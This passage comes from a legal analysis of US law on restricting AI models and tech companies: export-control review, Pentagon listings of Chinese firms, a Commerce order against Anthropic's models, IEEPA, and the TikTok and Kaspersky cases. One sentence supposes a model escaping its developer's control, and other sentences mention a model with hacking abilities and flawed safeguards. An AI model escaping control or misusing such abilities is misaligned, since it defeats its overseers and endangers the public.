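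Changji mainly argued that the text of ECRA does not allow Commerce to list a company for human rights abuses. The Act directs Commerce to list foreign persons who are a threat under a policy that covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appear in a separate paragraph of the Act's policies.

Katsas answered by citing a catch-all clause that lets Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry out the Act, unless the law otherwise prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of the Act's stated purposes, and nothing in the Act forbids listing a company for that reason. Changji's lawyers relied on familiar rules for reading statutes, such as the presumption that a list of permitted reasons excludes all others. Katsas accepted that such rules can settle close cases but did not think they could create a clear and mandatory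 prohibition.

The lawyers also cited a bill that would have added human rights abuses to the mandatory grounds for listing. Both houses had passed versions of it, and the lawyers argued that Congress would not have bothered if Commerce already had the power. Katsas replied that the bill would settle the dispute and turn a discretionary power into a duty. He added that courts may not use an unenacted bill to interpret an existing statute. Anthropic could expect the same answer if it relied on the Remote Access Security Act.

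Changji also argued that Commerce had broken its own regulation by giving no specific facts. Katsas doubted that ultra vires review covers breaches of regulations, because its purpose is to enforce limits set by Congress. Even if it did, he said, a court could not use it to re-examine the agency's evidence, since that would restore the review Congress had removed. The company lost, and the appeals court never considered whether the mill had used forced labour. BIS then added human rights to the listing criteria and cited the decision in support, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Amends EAR to Explicitly Include Protection of Human Rights* (2023).

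### The Pentagon's early defeats

The Pentagon's lists identify companies with ties to the Chinese military. Judges can review these listings under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so the quality of the evidence behind them matters.

In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest smartphone maker, under section 1237 of a 1998 defence act. An executive order barred Americans from holding shares in listed companies. The Pentagon gave no reasons for the listing until Xiaomi sued, and then produced a two-page memo. The memo relied on two facts: a Chinese ministry had given Xiaomi's chief executive an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics", and the company planned to invest in 5G and AI.

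In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal district court in Washington suspended the designation three days before the investment ban was due to start. He found that the memo misquoted the statute, making it broader than Congress had written it, and never explained how the two facts met the statute's criteria. The government argued that Xiaomi was "affiliated with" the Chinese military establishment, citing a dictionary definition that required only a "common purpose". Contreras held that Xiaomi did not meet the statutory criteria.

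That May, he granted a second injunction, this time to a Chinese software company, in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. Department of Defense* (2021). No appeals court ruled in either case. The Pentagon and Xiaomi jointly proposed a final order in *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021), and Luokung dropped its suit in June after a new executive order let Americans buy its shares again, according to Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021).

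### Hesai and DJI

By the time the next companies sued, Congress had given the Pentagon a broader statute. Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021 added a category of "military-civil fusion contributor". The category includes companies that knowingly receive help from the Chinese government through science and technology programmes begun by its military planners. In December 2024 Congress widened the law again and defined "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association". Congress also required the Pentagon to publish a justification for each listing and let it show classified evidence to the judge alone.

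The Pentagon had also learned to repair a weak record. It listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, in January 2024. After Hesai sued, the Pentagon withdrew the designation in October and immediately issued a new one with more grounds and evidence. The district court upheld the new designation in July 2025 in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense*. In September it also upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI. White & Case's *Court upholds Department of Defense designation of DJI* called the DJI ruling a "cautionary signal" for other companies.

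Both decisions have since been partly or wholly undone. On August 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit rejected most of DJI's arguments in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, in an opinion by Judge Bradley Garcia. DJI objected that the Pentagon had inferred from a news article that the company was receiving Chinese subsidies. The article reported that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", and that such centres receive cash and tax benefits. Garcia thought it reasonable to infer that DJI was getting some of those benefits.

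DJI won on one point. In the public version of the Pentagon's report, every word under the heading "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base" was blacked out. The district judge had upheld that finding anyway, using facts from elsewhere in the report and from the government's briefs. Under the long-standing *Chenery* principle, a court may judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave. Garcia sent the case back so the district judge could look at the classified reasons.

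Four days later Garcia ruled for Hesai on a different ground, due process, in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). A company has a right to due process only if the government has taken away its liberty or property. Under the "stigma-plus" rule, damage to its reputation counts only when combined with a loss of legal rights. In the leading case, a local police chief had put up notices forbidding shops to sell a woman alcohol. Garcia held that Hesai met this test because it had lost the right to compete for certain government contracts, so the Pentagon should have shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the listing final.

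DJI had also made a due process claim, but it argued only that the listing shut it out of its trade. That argument was hard to sustain because DJI, by one estimate, held 90% of the world's consumer drone market.

The government argued that national security justified designating Hesai without warning it first. Garcia replied that the government had to show a particular need for speed or surprise, and that it had not explained how a warning would let a publicly traded company hide its ties. But he left the designation in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, because of the security interests the government had raised. By then, Hesai was also on the 2026 list.

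### Why WuXi won

WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers, won the clearest recent victory. The Pentagon listed it in June 2026 under the broadest version of the statute so far, and Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the designation on August 7 in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026).

The Pentagon had concluded that a Chinese state-owned group owned more than 5% of WuXi, but its sources described a fund that had put 5.32% of its own money into WuXi shares. WuXi calculated that the holding was worth about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company. The Pentagon also took a Chinese government table of approved drug studies as proof that WuXi had run research with universities and a hospital linked to the military, but the table listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. Boasberg noted that the same table listed the University of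 Michigan as the applicant for a study, a role closer to the approval than WuXi's, so the Pentagon's reasoning might make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

Broader definitions help the government, since "close formal or informal association" is much easier to prove than ownership or control, but the Pentagon still lost here because its report had misdescribed the evidence. A change in the standard of deference can't explain why some companies won and others lost, since Contreras and Boasberg cited the same appeals court decision for the rule that judges defer heavily on national security. The outcomes depended on the conclusions the judges were asked to defer to. Judges will accept a debatable inference, such as the one about DJI's subsidies, but not a conclusion that the agency never explained or that its own sources contradict. A federal judge in California took a similar view of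 the evidence when she reviewed the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, writing in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that "the record is slim".

Boasberg also concluded that WuXi could not wait for a final judgment because customers were cancelling work and moving to competitors. A company usually cannot recover such losses from the federal government, which is immune from most claims for damages. The government said the losses were small compared with WuXi's annual revenue of $6.7 billion, but Boasberg found that they were still growing and that customers who had moved a drug programme were unlikely to return.

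In November the Pentagon took WuXi off the list to comply with the order but reserved the right to relist the company, according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), a report in China's state-run *Global Times* that cites the official notice.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

No court has applied any of this to an AI model under export control. The only known case in which a court could have done so was *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, which an Anthropic customer filed in Washington on June 23, 2026, eleven days after the letter.

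Legion, based in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and runs it on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the letter covered them directly. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion's complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that falls behind in AI cannot catch up later. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction.

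Legion LegalTech alleged that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The APA claim had to overcome the exemption in § 4821. The IEEPA claim, which included an argument that Fable's answers were "informational materials", was difficult because Lutnick had cited a different statute. That left the ECRA claim, which was subject to the test in *Changji Esquel*.

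A customer could probably sue over an order addressed to its supplier. A plaintiff needs an injury that the order caused and that a court can remedy. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge rules that applied to carmakers, because the rules were likely to reduce fuel sales. Legion's Canadian developers were among the people Lutnick wanted excluded. Its American staff lost access only because Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so the order arguably caused their injury as well.

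A customer would have more trouble with a due process claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, because the decision affected them only indirectly. The government could argue that action against Anthropic also affects its users only indirectly, regardless of their contracts.

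Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Legion might have had an argument for continuing because Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose the controls, but restoring access had removed the harm it wanted the court to stop. The court therefore did not rule on whether using a hosted model is an export.

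### If a developer sued over its own letter

Suppose Commerce sends another letter like the one of June 12, and this time the developer goes to court in Washington.

The developer's APA claims would almost certainly fail. The developer might argue that an order outside ECRA's limits is not a function exercised "under" ECRA, but Changji also accused Commerce of going outside the Act, and the exemption still applied. Losing the APA claims would be a serious setback. Anthropic's finding that much weaker models could write the same exploit is the sort of evidence that matters in an APA case, but a judge would probably not weigh it under ultra vires review.

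An ultra vires claim based on the meaning of "export" would be stronger than Changji's, though still more likely to fail than succeed. The developer would argue that answering a user's question is neither a shipment abroad nor a deemed export. Commerce would reply that ECRA's definition of exporting "includes" those two things without being limited to them, and would also cite the catch-all clause that defeated Changji. But the developer would be disputing whether a hosted model involves any export for Commerce to control, which a judge might see as a limit on the agency's jurisdiction. In Changji's case, everyone accepted that the shipments were exports, and the dispute was about Commerce's reason for stopping them. The major questions doctrine would help less than it does in an ordinary case, because it addresses a lack of clear authorisation, while an ultra vires claim requires a clear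 prohibition.

The developer could also argue that Commerce skipped the process ECRA requires for identifying emerging technologies. This argument comes closer to relying on a specific command from Congress. But Lutnick's letter had a separate basis in the military-intelligence regulation, and the developer would have to defeat both grounds, just as WuXi had to defeat all three of the Pentagon's findings.

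Ultra vires review is least helpful for arguments about the regulation. Many of Anthropic's best arguments came from BIS's own rules and guidance: the meaning of "release", the advisory opinions on cloud software, and the reference to "specific exports". Katsas doubted that a court could hear such arguments, and he held that the ordinary limits on deference to an agency's reading of its own rules, from *Kisor v. Wilkie*, do not apply in ultra vires review. A developer could make a court address these points by ignoring the letter and raising them as a defence if prosecuted, but it is hard to imagine a company trying this when wilful violations carry prison sentences of up to 20 years.

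A due process claim looks more promising since *Hesai*. The developer would have to identify what it had lost. An export letter does not automatically exclude it from government contracts, and a company with other models to sell would struggle, as DJI did, to show that it had been driven out of its trade. Its existing customer contracts would be a better basis for the claim. The government would argue that it could not wait for a hearing, and it would have a better case than the Pentagon had against Hesai, because a seriously flawed model could do harm during the days a hearing takes. But urgency only justifies postponing the hearing, and Lutnick's letters did not provide for one afterwards either. A free-speech claim would also survive the exemption.

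The developer could probably show irreparable harm easily, for the reasons Boasberg gave in WuXi's case. It would also need a serious legal claim, and Changji was denied an injunction because it lacked one. Even if the developer won on due process, it might get only what Hesai got, which was the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it while the restriction stayed in force.

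## Can the president use IEEPA against an American AI model?

Much of the dispute over Lutnick's letter was about whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. The president could avoid that issue by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which covers almost any dealing in property that a foreigner has an interest in. It is the usual basis for economic sanctions, and presidents have invoked it more than 70 times. The Supreme Court ended its use for tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) but left in place the president's power to prohibit transactions.

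A developer could challenge an IEEPA order in court more easily than an export control, because Congress exempted ECRA from the APA but did not exempt IEEPA. If the developer sued the department that carried out the order, a judge could consider whether the department gave good reasons, as well as whether the statute allowed the order.

### A foreign threat

The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter lets the president act only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". He must first declare a national emergency about that threat. He may use the powers only to deal with that threat, and a new threat needs a new declaration.

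Declaring an emergency is easy. The president has to report to Congress, and the emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, but renewal is routine. The first IEEPA emergency, over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force more than four decades later. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. In the tariff cases, the government argued that courts cannot review a declaration.

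For a model with hacking abilities, the president might not need to declare a new emergency. In 2015 President Obama declared one over malicious cyber activity by people abroad. According to the Institute for Law & AI, President Biden relied on that declaration in his 2023 order on AI, which led to a 2024 proposal. It would have required cloud companies to check their foreign customers and report any customer who might be training a model capable of malicious hacking.

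Anthropic could argue that any danger from Fable comes from software written in San Francisco. The government would answer that the threat comes from the foreign hackers and intelligence services who would use it, and a judge would probably accept that. IEEPA is a poor fit for other risks, however serious, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping an American build a weapon, because the government would find it harder to trace those dangers to a foreign source.

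### A foreign interest

Once there is an emergency, the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section lets the president "regulate", "prevent or prohibit" many dealings in property, including its use, transfer and export. But the section covers only property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

IEEPA applies most clearly to foreign users. A programmer in Toronto who subscribes to Fable has a contractual right to use it, so the president could forbid Anthropic to deal with him without showing that any technology had left the country. The statute's wording also covers an Indian student in Ohio because he is a foreign national, even though he never sees the model's weights. The Institute for Law & AI suggested a milder restriction that would require American laboratories to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad.

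An American citizen's subscription to an American model is harder to block under IEEPA, because neither party is foreign. The government might argue that the developer's foreign investors have an interest in the model. Ordinarily, a shareholder owns part of a company but not the company's property, so a Canadian pension fund with shares in Google does not have an interest in Gemini. However, courts have read "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the Treasury keep an Illinois charity's assets frozen, reasoning that who benefits from property matters more than who holds legal title to it.

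That charity was raising money to spend abroad, which is very different from a foreign investor hoping for a dividend. If a small foreign shareholding were enough, a president could declare an emergency and close almost any large American company. The president would have a better case if a foreign government held a large stake and had some control over the technology, but the obvious order would then be against the investor, not the customers.

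The president might not need to restrict American users directly, because an order limited to foreigners could lead a company that cannot check nationality to cut everyone off, as happened in June. Companies have reason to be cautious, since a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, while a company that acts in good faith to comply is immune from lawsuits over what it did. An American customer who lost access because the company read the order too cautiously would probably have nobody to sue for damages.

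### The exception for information

IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials". Lawyers call this exception the Berman Amendment, after Representative Howard Berman, who proposed it. The 1988 version protected publications, films, tapes and "other informational materials". In 1994 Congress added "information" and extended the protection to any "format or medium of transmission". It also added CD-ROMs and news wire feeds to the list of examples and made clear that the list was not complete.

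An answer from Fable to the programmer in Toronto looks like the export of information, and Legion LegalTech made roughly this argument in its lawsuit. The government could reply that Anthropic sells a service rather than a finished work. The Treasury's sanctions regulations for countries such as Iran have long denied the exemption to materials that did not fully exist when the parties made their deal, and a model composes each answer on request. But the statute contains no such limit, and after *Loper Bright* a court need not accept the Treasury's reading. The exemption's coverage of news wire feeds also weakens the government's argument, because newspapers subscribe to them for stories that nobody has written yet.

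It is less clear whether the exception covers the model's weights, and the Institute for Law & AI left the question open. A file of numbers is literally information, but most of the items Congress listed are things people read, watch or listen to. In discussing free speech, the Institute pointed out that weights serve as instructions to a computer and that humans cannot read them. The government could make the same point here, although Congress's list includes CD-ROMs, which carried software as well as encyclopaedias.

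The Berman Amendment has its own exception for exports "otherwise controlled" under two sections of an older export law. Congress repealed both sections in 2018, the year it enacted ECRA. The government would argue that controls under ECRA have replaced those in the repealed sections, and a developer would argue that the cross-reference no longer has any effect. Even if the government won that argument, it would still have to show that export law controlled whatever was crossing the border, which again raises the dispute over hosted access.

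The Berman Amendment protects imports and exports, so it may protect the student in Ohio less than the programmer in Toronto. If the servers are in Virginia, the student's answers never cross a border. Read literally, IEEPA might give the president more power over a foreigner who uses Fable inside the United States than over one who uses it from abroad. A judge might avoid that odd result by relying on the word "indirectly" in the amendment, or on the First Amendment.

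### What the Court decided about tariffs

In early 2025 President Trump declared two emergencies, over illegal drugs and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Small businesses and a group of 12 states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA's power to "regulate ... importation" does not include a power to tax imports.

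Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined the parts that interpret the statute. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the government conceded that the president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. Its case therefore depended on two words in IEEPA, "regulate" and "importation", which are separated by 16 other words.

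Roberts noted that IEEPA lists nine things a president may do and never mentions duties or tariffs. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates securities trading, for example, but nobody thinks it can tax that trading. IEEPA also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. No earlier president had found a tariff power in the statute in nearly fifty years.

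The government argued that a president who can ban imports must be able to do something milder, such as impose tariffs on them. Roberts answered that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the other powers in IEEPA because they raise revenue.

The six justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Roberts relied on it in parts of the opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined. Those parts are not binding precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The three justices thought a power this large needed clear authorisation from Congress, even in an emergency statute and even though tariffs affect foreign relations. But Roberts stressed that the tariff power belongs to Congress alone, and he left room for a different approach to "other powers that implicate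 foreign affairs".

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. She paired IEEPA's nine verbs with the eleven kinds of dealing they apply to and counted 99 actions a president can take. Apart from the disputed one, regulating importation, none of them raises revenue. She wrote that import quotas and quarantines fit comfortably among these actions, but tariffs do not.

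Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He regarded tariffs as a traditional way to regulate imports. President Nixon imposed a 10% tariff on almost all imports in 1971, and a court upheld it under the same wording in IEEPA's predecessor. Kavanaugh thought it made little sense that a president could block every Chinese import but could not charge a $1 tariff on any of them. He also argued that the major questions doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs cases.

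### Why a ban is different from a tax

A ban on a model raises no revenue, and "prohibit" is one of the nine verbs in IEEPA's grant of power. Roberts gave "prohibiting transactions" as an example of what those verbs allow. According to Kavanaugh, neither the challengers nor the majority disputed that a president can stop all imports from a country. The text therefore gives a president a firmer basis for banning American developers' foreign sales than for charging a fee on them. The fee might well fail in court, because the decision apparently rules out every kind of financial exaction, according to an essay in the legal publication Lawfare.

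But the ruling also gives developers an argument, because Roberts described the nine verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Government lawyers will say that Anthropic sells its models abroad, so it is one of those domestic actors. Anthropic could reply that the president may control its foreign sales but not its dealings with customers in Ohio. Anthropic's reading is better, because each verb applies only to property in which a foreigner has an interest. Roberts did not settle the point, and he expressly declined to define the limits of the power to "regulate".

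The history of IEEPA's use also helps developers. The majority treated the lack of any earlier IEEPA tariff as strong evidence that the president had no power to impose one. Likewise, no president appears to have used IEEPA to keep Americans from a product that an American-owned company made in the United States.

Developers would be taking a risk by relying heavily on the major questions doctrine, however, because only three justices have applied it to IEEPA. Kavanaugh's group would not use it in foreign affairs, and Kagan's group thinks the Court should not demand special clarity from Congress at all. A developer's most likely way to get five votes is to argue that the ordinary meaning of "any interest" does not cover a domestic subscription. Kavanaugh's group might be open to that argument, since a ban on domestic use is hard to describe as foreign affairs.

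Lawyers already disagree about how far the decision goes. The Cato Institute ranks it with *Youngstown* among the most significant judicial rejections of executive power. Another essay in Lawfare suggests, more cautiously, that some justices may have cared more about which branch holds the power than about whether the action involved foreign affairs. On that view, the president would have a stronger case for cutting off a foreign intelligence service than for regulating what Americans buy from each other, because he has some foreign affairs powers of his own but the power over domestic commerce belongs to Congress.

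The government might also cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) to defend an order that fell just outside IEEPA's wording. The Court let President Carter's settlement with Iran suspend Americans' legal claims against the country, although IEEPA did not authorise this, because it treated the statute as a sign that Congress accepted broad presidential action. But Roberts called the case "exceedingly narrow", and it would be risky to rest a ban on it now.

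### The Kaspersky ban

The clearest use of IEEPA against software came under Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019 to protect the supply chain for information and communications technology. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in technology designed, made or supplied by a company under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary." Commerce must find an undue or unacceptable risk, such as sabotage or subversion of information and communications technology in the United States (Nixon Peabody, 2024).

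According to International Trade Insights (2024), Commerce issued its first ban under the order in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) stated that Kaspersky's American subsidiary, its affiliates and its parent companies could no longer provide antivirus software or cybersecurity services to Americans. The next day, the Treasury sanctioned twelve of the company's senior leaders. Kaspersky soon announced that it would close its American operations.

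Kaspersky's American subsidiary was a Massachusetts corporation, but that did not protect it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) found a foreign interest because a Russian company held rights to the intellectual property in the software. It also cited the subsidiary's ownership, the sale of licences through a Swiss company, and the storage of customers' data in Switzerland. This does not mean that any one of these connections would be enough, because Russian control was also required. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to obey requests from Russia's security service.

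Commerce feared that Russia could order Kaspersky to steal data or install malicious code, because antivirus programs have full access to the computers they run on. Its objection did not depend on how well the software caught viruses. Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and operations, but Commerce thought this would do little good while employees in Russia could still access the systems.

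This reasoning does not apply to Anthropic because it is an American company, and no foreign adversary has the legal power to make it misuse its access to customers. A flaw in Fable's safeguards is a product defect, which is a different problem from foreign coercion. The president could remove the adversary requirement with a new executive order, but IEEPA itself would still require a foreign threat and a foreign interest.

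The supply-chain rules are also slow. The Justice Department referred Kaspersky to Commerce in August 2021. Commerce subpoenaed the company in May 2022, gave it preliminary findings in October 2023, and considered its written reply before deciding in June 2024, whereas Anthropic got 90 minutes. A president in a hurry would probably issue an order directly under IEEPA, although a thinner record would make the order easier to challenge under the APA.

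A Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7 is a much closer match for Kaspersky, because its developer is subject to Chinese law and Commerce's regulations name China as a foreign adversary. The Institute for Law & AI thought the government could also use IEEPA to require foreign companies to meet safety and security standards before selling access to Americans. An American start-up that builds its product on a Chinese model's published weights might be more exposed than Anthropic, because the Kaspersky decision also covered Kaspersky software that other companies had built into their own products.

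Even there, the Berman Amendment could be an obstacle. A chatbot, unlike an antivirus program, mainly produces text for people to read, and the amendment's exception for items under export control does not apply to imports. Federal judges relied on the amendment in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok, a Chinese-owned service that also consists largely of material people watch and read.

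## What do the TikTok and WeChat cases show about banning a digital service?

The federal government has twice tried to force Chinese-owned apps out of the American market. In 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok and WeChat, and judges blocked the bans. In 2024 Congress passed a statute aimed at TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it. The two attempts rested on different law and very different evidence, so the rulings give only some support to the common view that courts defer to Congress but not to orders a president improvises.

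### The 2020 bans

TikTok, a video-sharing app, belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. WeChat, which combines messaging, social media and payments, belongs to another Chinese company, Tencent. On August 6, 2020, Trump issued an order against each app, relying on the emergency he had declared in 2019 over foreign technology. He said China could use the apps to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda.

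On September 18, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross listed the transactions he was banning. He barred American app stores from distributing or updating the apps and American internet companies from hosting them, but he did not forbid anyone to use them. Officials could aim a similar order at the cloud companies that run an AI model.

WeChat's users were the first to win in court. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the federal court in San Francisco blocked the ban nationwide on September 19, the day before it was due to start. About 19 million people in the United States used the app regularly. Many were Chinese speakers with no other way to reach relatives in China, where the government blocks Western alternatives such as WhatsApp. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental-health charity that served more than 400 clients through WeChat, most of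 them elderly or with little English.

Beeler found "serious questions" about whether the ban violated the users' freedom of speech, which is an easier standard to meet than showing that they would probably win. Even if the ban had nothing to do with what people said on WeChat, as the government argued, Beeler thought it burdened substantially more speech than necessary. Officials had considerable evidence about China in general but only "modest" evidence about WeChat, and they could have taken smaller steps, such as keeping the app off government devices. She was not persuaded by the users' IEEPA claim, which relied only on the exception for personal communications. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *Another Court Rejects Trump's Censorial Anti-TikTok EO*, the Justice Department later gave her more security evidence and asked her to suspend the injunction, but she refused.

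Judge Carl Nichols in Washington heard TikTok's own lawsuit, *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*. On September 27, 2020, he blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to start. He left the other four prohibitions for a later hearing. Those would have shut down the app for existing users from November 12. In a second opinion, on December 7, he blocked all five.

Nichols relied on two exceptions in IEEPA. The Berman Amendment protects informational materials, and the other exception protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value. The government argued that it was regulating only deals between businesses. But IEEPA also forbids regulating protected material "indirectly", so Nichols looked at the goals in Commerce's decision memo, which were to keep Americans' data from China and to stop Chinese propaganda. The memo described the data as including text, images, video and audio. Nichols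 reasoned that these are informational materials and that cutting off TikTok's suppliers regulated them indirectly.

He illustrated the test with the New York Times. He suggested that the government might be able to close the newspaper for smuggling drugs alongside its papers, but could not close it to keep out Russian propaganda, even by barring banks and ink suppliers from dealing with it.

Nichols also found that Ross had probably acted arbitrarily under the APA. Trump had separately ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and Commerce's memo treated a complete sale as the only way to remove the risk. Yet Ross never considered making the ban depend on whether a sale went through. The government's lawyers conceded that the ban would have taken effect even after a sale.

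Three people who made money from TikTok videos won a separate case in Philadelphia, *Marland v. Trump*. One of them earned $5,000 to $10,000 per brand video, according to the opinion attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Appeal* (2020). Judge Wendy Beetlestone refused them emergency relief on September 26 but blocked all of Ross's TikTok prohibitions on October 30. She relied on the Berman Amendment and, unlike Nichols, looked at the effect of the prohibitions more than their purpose. ASIL Insights (2021) quotes her conclusion that users would be "prevented from exchanging data on the app".

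The government argued that Congress, not the courts, should supervise the use of IEEPA. Both judges rejected this argument and reviewed Commerce's prohibitions under the APA.

The Biden administration revoked both of Trump's orders in June 2021 and dropped the appeals, so no appeals court decided whether the judges had read IEEPA correctly. Other judges may follow these rulings but do not have to.

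### A statute for TikTok

During 2021 and 2022, officials negotiated with ByteDance over security measures that would have let it keep TikTok, but concluded that its proposal was inadequate. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The Act barred companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States starting January 19, 2025, unless a "qualified divestiture" ended Chinese control.

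The president can extend the Act to another app if a company controlled by a foreign adversary runs it and he finds that it poses a significant security threat. The app must let users create and share content, and the company must have more than a million monthly users. A Chinese chatbot might qualify, but Anthropic's would not.

TikTok and some of its users sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the Act on December 6, 2024. The court assumed that strict scrutiny applied, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and found that the Act passed even that test. TikTok then went to the Supreme Court. The D.C. Circuit had rejected several constitutional claims, but the justices took up only the free speech claim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*.

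The Supreme Court heard the case on January 10, 2025, and upheld the Act a week later, without dissent, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The Court was not sure that the First Amendment applied, because the Act regulated who controlled a company and did not directly regulate speech. But a ban would clearly burden the expression of TikTok's 170 million American users, so the Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment did apply. Justice Sotomayor thought earlier cases had settled that it did.

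The Court then applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test for laws that do not depend on what people say. Such a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Court found that keeping Americans' data from China was an important interest unrelated to the content of the videos. TikTok collected extensive information about its users and their phone contacts, and Chinese law could compel ByteDance to hand it over.

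TikTok argued that China was unlikely to obtain user data through the app, since it had better ways to gather intelligence. The Court gave "substantial deference" to Congress's prediction. It held that the government had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and that this was enough even if China had not yet obtained data this way.

The justices also thought the Act was narrow enough, because ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok. Intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to choose the option that restricts speech least, so the justices did not have to decide whether disclosure rules or limits on data sharing would have worked as well.

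The government had also argued that China might secretly change what Americans saw on TikTok. This argument was riskier, because a law aimed at content normally faces strict scrutiny. The Court avoided the problem by finding that Congress would have passed the Act over its concerns about data collection alone. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but had "serious reservations" about calling the law content neutral. He was pleased that the Court had not endorsed the manipulation argument, since journalists and publishers also make undisclosed choices about what to show people.

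The Court relied only on the public record, not on the classified evidence that the government had filed and TikTok's lawyers could not see. Because the technology was new and the Court had little time, it also warned against reading the decision broadly. It wrote that a law targeting any other speaker would need "a distinct inquiry".

### A year without enforcement

TikTok went offline on the night of January 18, just before the Act took effect. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) noted that service returned before many users noticed the outage. Trump, who was about to return to office, had promised not to punish the companies that supplied TikTok. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*, he had also asked the Supreme Court to delay the ban, but the opinion did not mention his request.

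On January 20 Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days. The Act allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. Trump did not use that procedure and instead issued further orders in April, June and September. Apple and Google restored the app to their stores in February, despite possible fines of up to $5,000 per user. Attorney General Pam Bondi sent companies letters promising that the government would not pursue them.

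On September 25, 2025, Trump declared that a planned joint venture would be a qualified divestiture and gave the parties another 120 days to complete it. The deal closed on January 22, 2026, and the joint venture has run TikTok's American service since. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each took 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% stake at which the Act counts a company as controlled by a foreign adversary.

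The venture was to retrain TikTok's recommendation algorithm on American data, but it licensed the algorithm from ByteDance. Critics questioned whether this complied with the Act, which bars cooperation with the former owner on the algorithm. Under the Act, the president decides whether the arrangement complies.

The TikTok ban had almost no effect for a year, even though Congress had passed it and every justice had upheld it, because the Act relies on the Attorney General, who did not enforce it. A statute requiring the government to halt dangerous AI models could fail in the same way if a president preferred to negotiate with the developer.

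### Did the courts simply defer to Congress?

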